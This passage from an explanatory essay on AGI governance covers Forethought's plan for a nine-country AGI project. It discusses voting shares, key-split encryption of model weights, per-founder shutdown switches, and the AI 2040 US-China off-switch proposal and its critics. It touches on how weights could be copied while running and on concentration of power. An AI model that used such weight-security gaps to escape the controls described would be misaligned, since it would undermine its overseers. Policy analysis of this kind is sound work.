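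A companion note, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), sets out a detailed plan. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project. Its voting rules would work like this:

- The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes and could make ordinary decisions alone.
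- Major decisions, such as releasing weights or changing the AI's basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- The other eight founders would share 15 per cent, and countries that stay out but follow the rules would share 10 per cent.
- Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies couldn't vote.

The requirement that six of the nine founders agree matters more than the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. It would then have two-thirds alone but would still need five other founders, so four founders acting together could block a major decision. The United States would have reason to describe any decision they might block as an ordinary one.

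The plan would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of the key, to stop the United States from taking over. Six founders would have to combine their parts to unlock the model. Cryptographers have known how to divide a key this way since 1979. For example, suppose the key is the height at which a hidden parabola crosses the vertical axis, and five people each know a different point elsewhere on the parabola. Any three of them can work out the key because three points determine a parabola, but two can't because infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points.

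The encryption protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. Computers have to unlock the model to run it, and whoever controls the building might copy it then. Half the data centres would be in the United States. The plan depends on the encryption being technically feasible. It also adds switches that would let each founder's leaders shut down the data centres.

The plan is modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation that ran a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, member states voted in proportion to their use of the system, and a company set up by the American government managed it for its first 15 years. Intelsat began with temporary rules, and so would the AGI treaty, which would require a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Until then, votes would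 be fixed so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens.

A deadline is an improvement on the promise of nuclear disarmament, which had none. But the founders would negotiate the permanent arrangement while holding a monopoly on the most powerful AI, so they would have little reason to concede much.

The coalition would also do less to protect outsiders than members. Only about a tenth of the world's people live in the nine founding countries. If their governments voted to rule everyone else, the vote would authorise the misuse, and each government would be helping the others commit it. The draft treaty promises countries that follow the rules a share of the profits, access to some models and respect for their sovereignty, but those countries would need some power of their own to enforce that promise.

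The United States might not join. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the country controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing, too much for any mid-sized economy to match alone. Forethought therefore suggests that other democracies unite first and then bargain using things the United States can't easily replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

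Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, while Hadshar and Davidson thought a single Western project would probably do more harm than good. These views differ less than they seem to, because the coalition plan is mainly an improvement on an American state project, and its author still worries that it would concentrate more power than well-regulated private companies would.

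### Power to stop without power to use

The shutdown switches partly avoid the original trade-off. Someone who can only turn off the leader's AI can check the leader's power but can't use the AI to design a plague. Several countries could therefore hold switches without increasing the number of people able to misuse the AI directly.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026, relies on such switches between the United States and China. It recommends that the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also make AI companies more open and spread power across more companies and countries. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra calls the plan essentially an arms control deal that would let both countries take their time without fearing that the other was racing ahead.

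The plan would leave no sole leader, but it shows a problem any off-switch would have. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the countries would have no agreed way to settle a dispute before one of them destroyed the other's most valuable investments and suffered the same in return, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In reply to this critique, a defender of the plan says it at least puts the most advanced AI in more hands and lets the public see more of what is happening. That is a reasonable defence of the plan as a whole, but it doesn't give the countries a way to settle disputes.

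Using the switch would be even harder with a sole leader, because doing so could also end the public's protection from everyone else. A threat to use it would be more believable if the switch could stop the leader's armed robots and research without shutting down the systems that protect the public, and if someone else could operate those systems.
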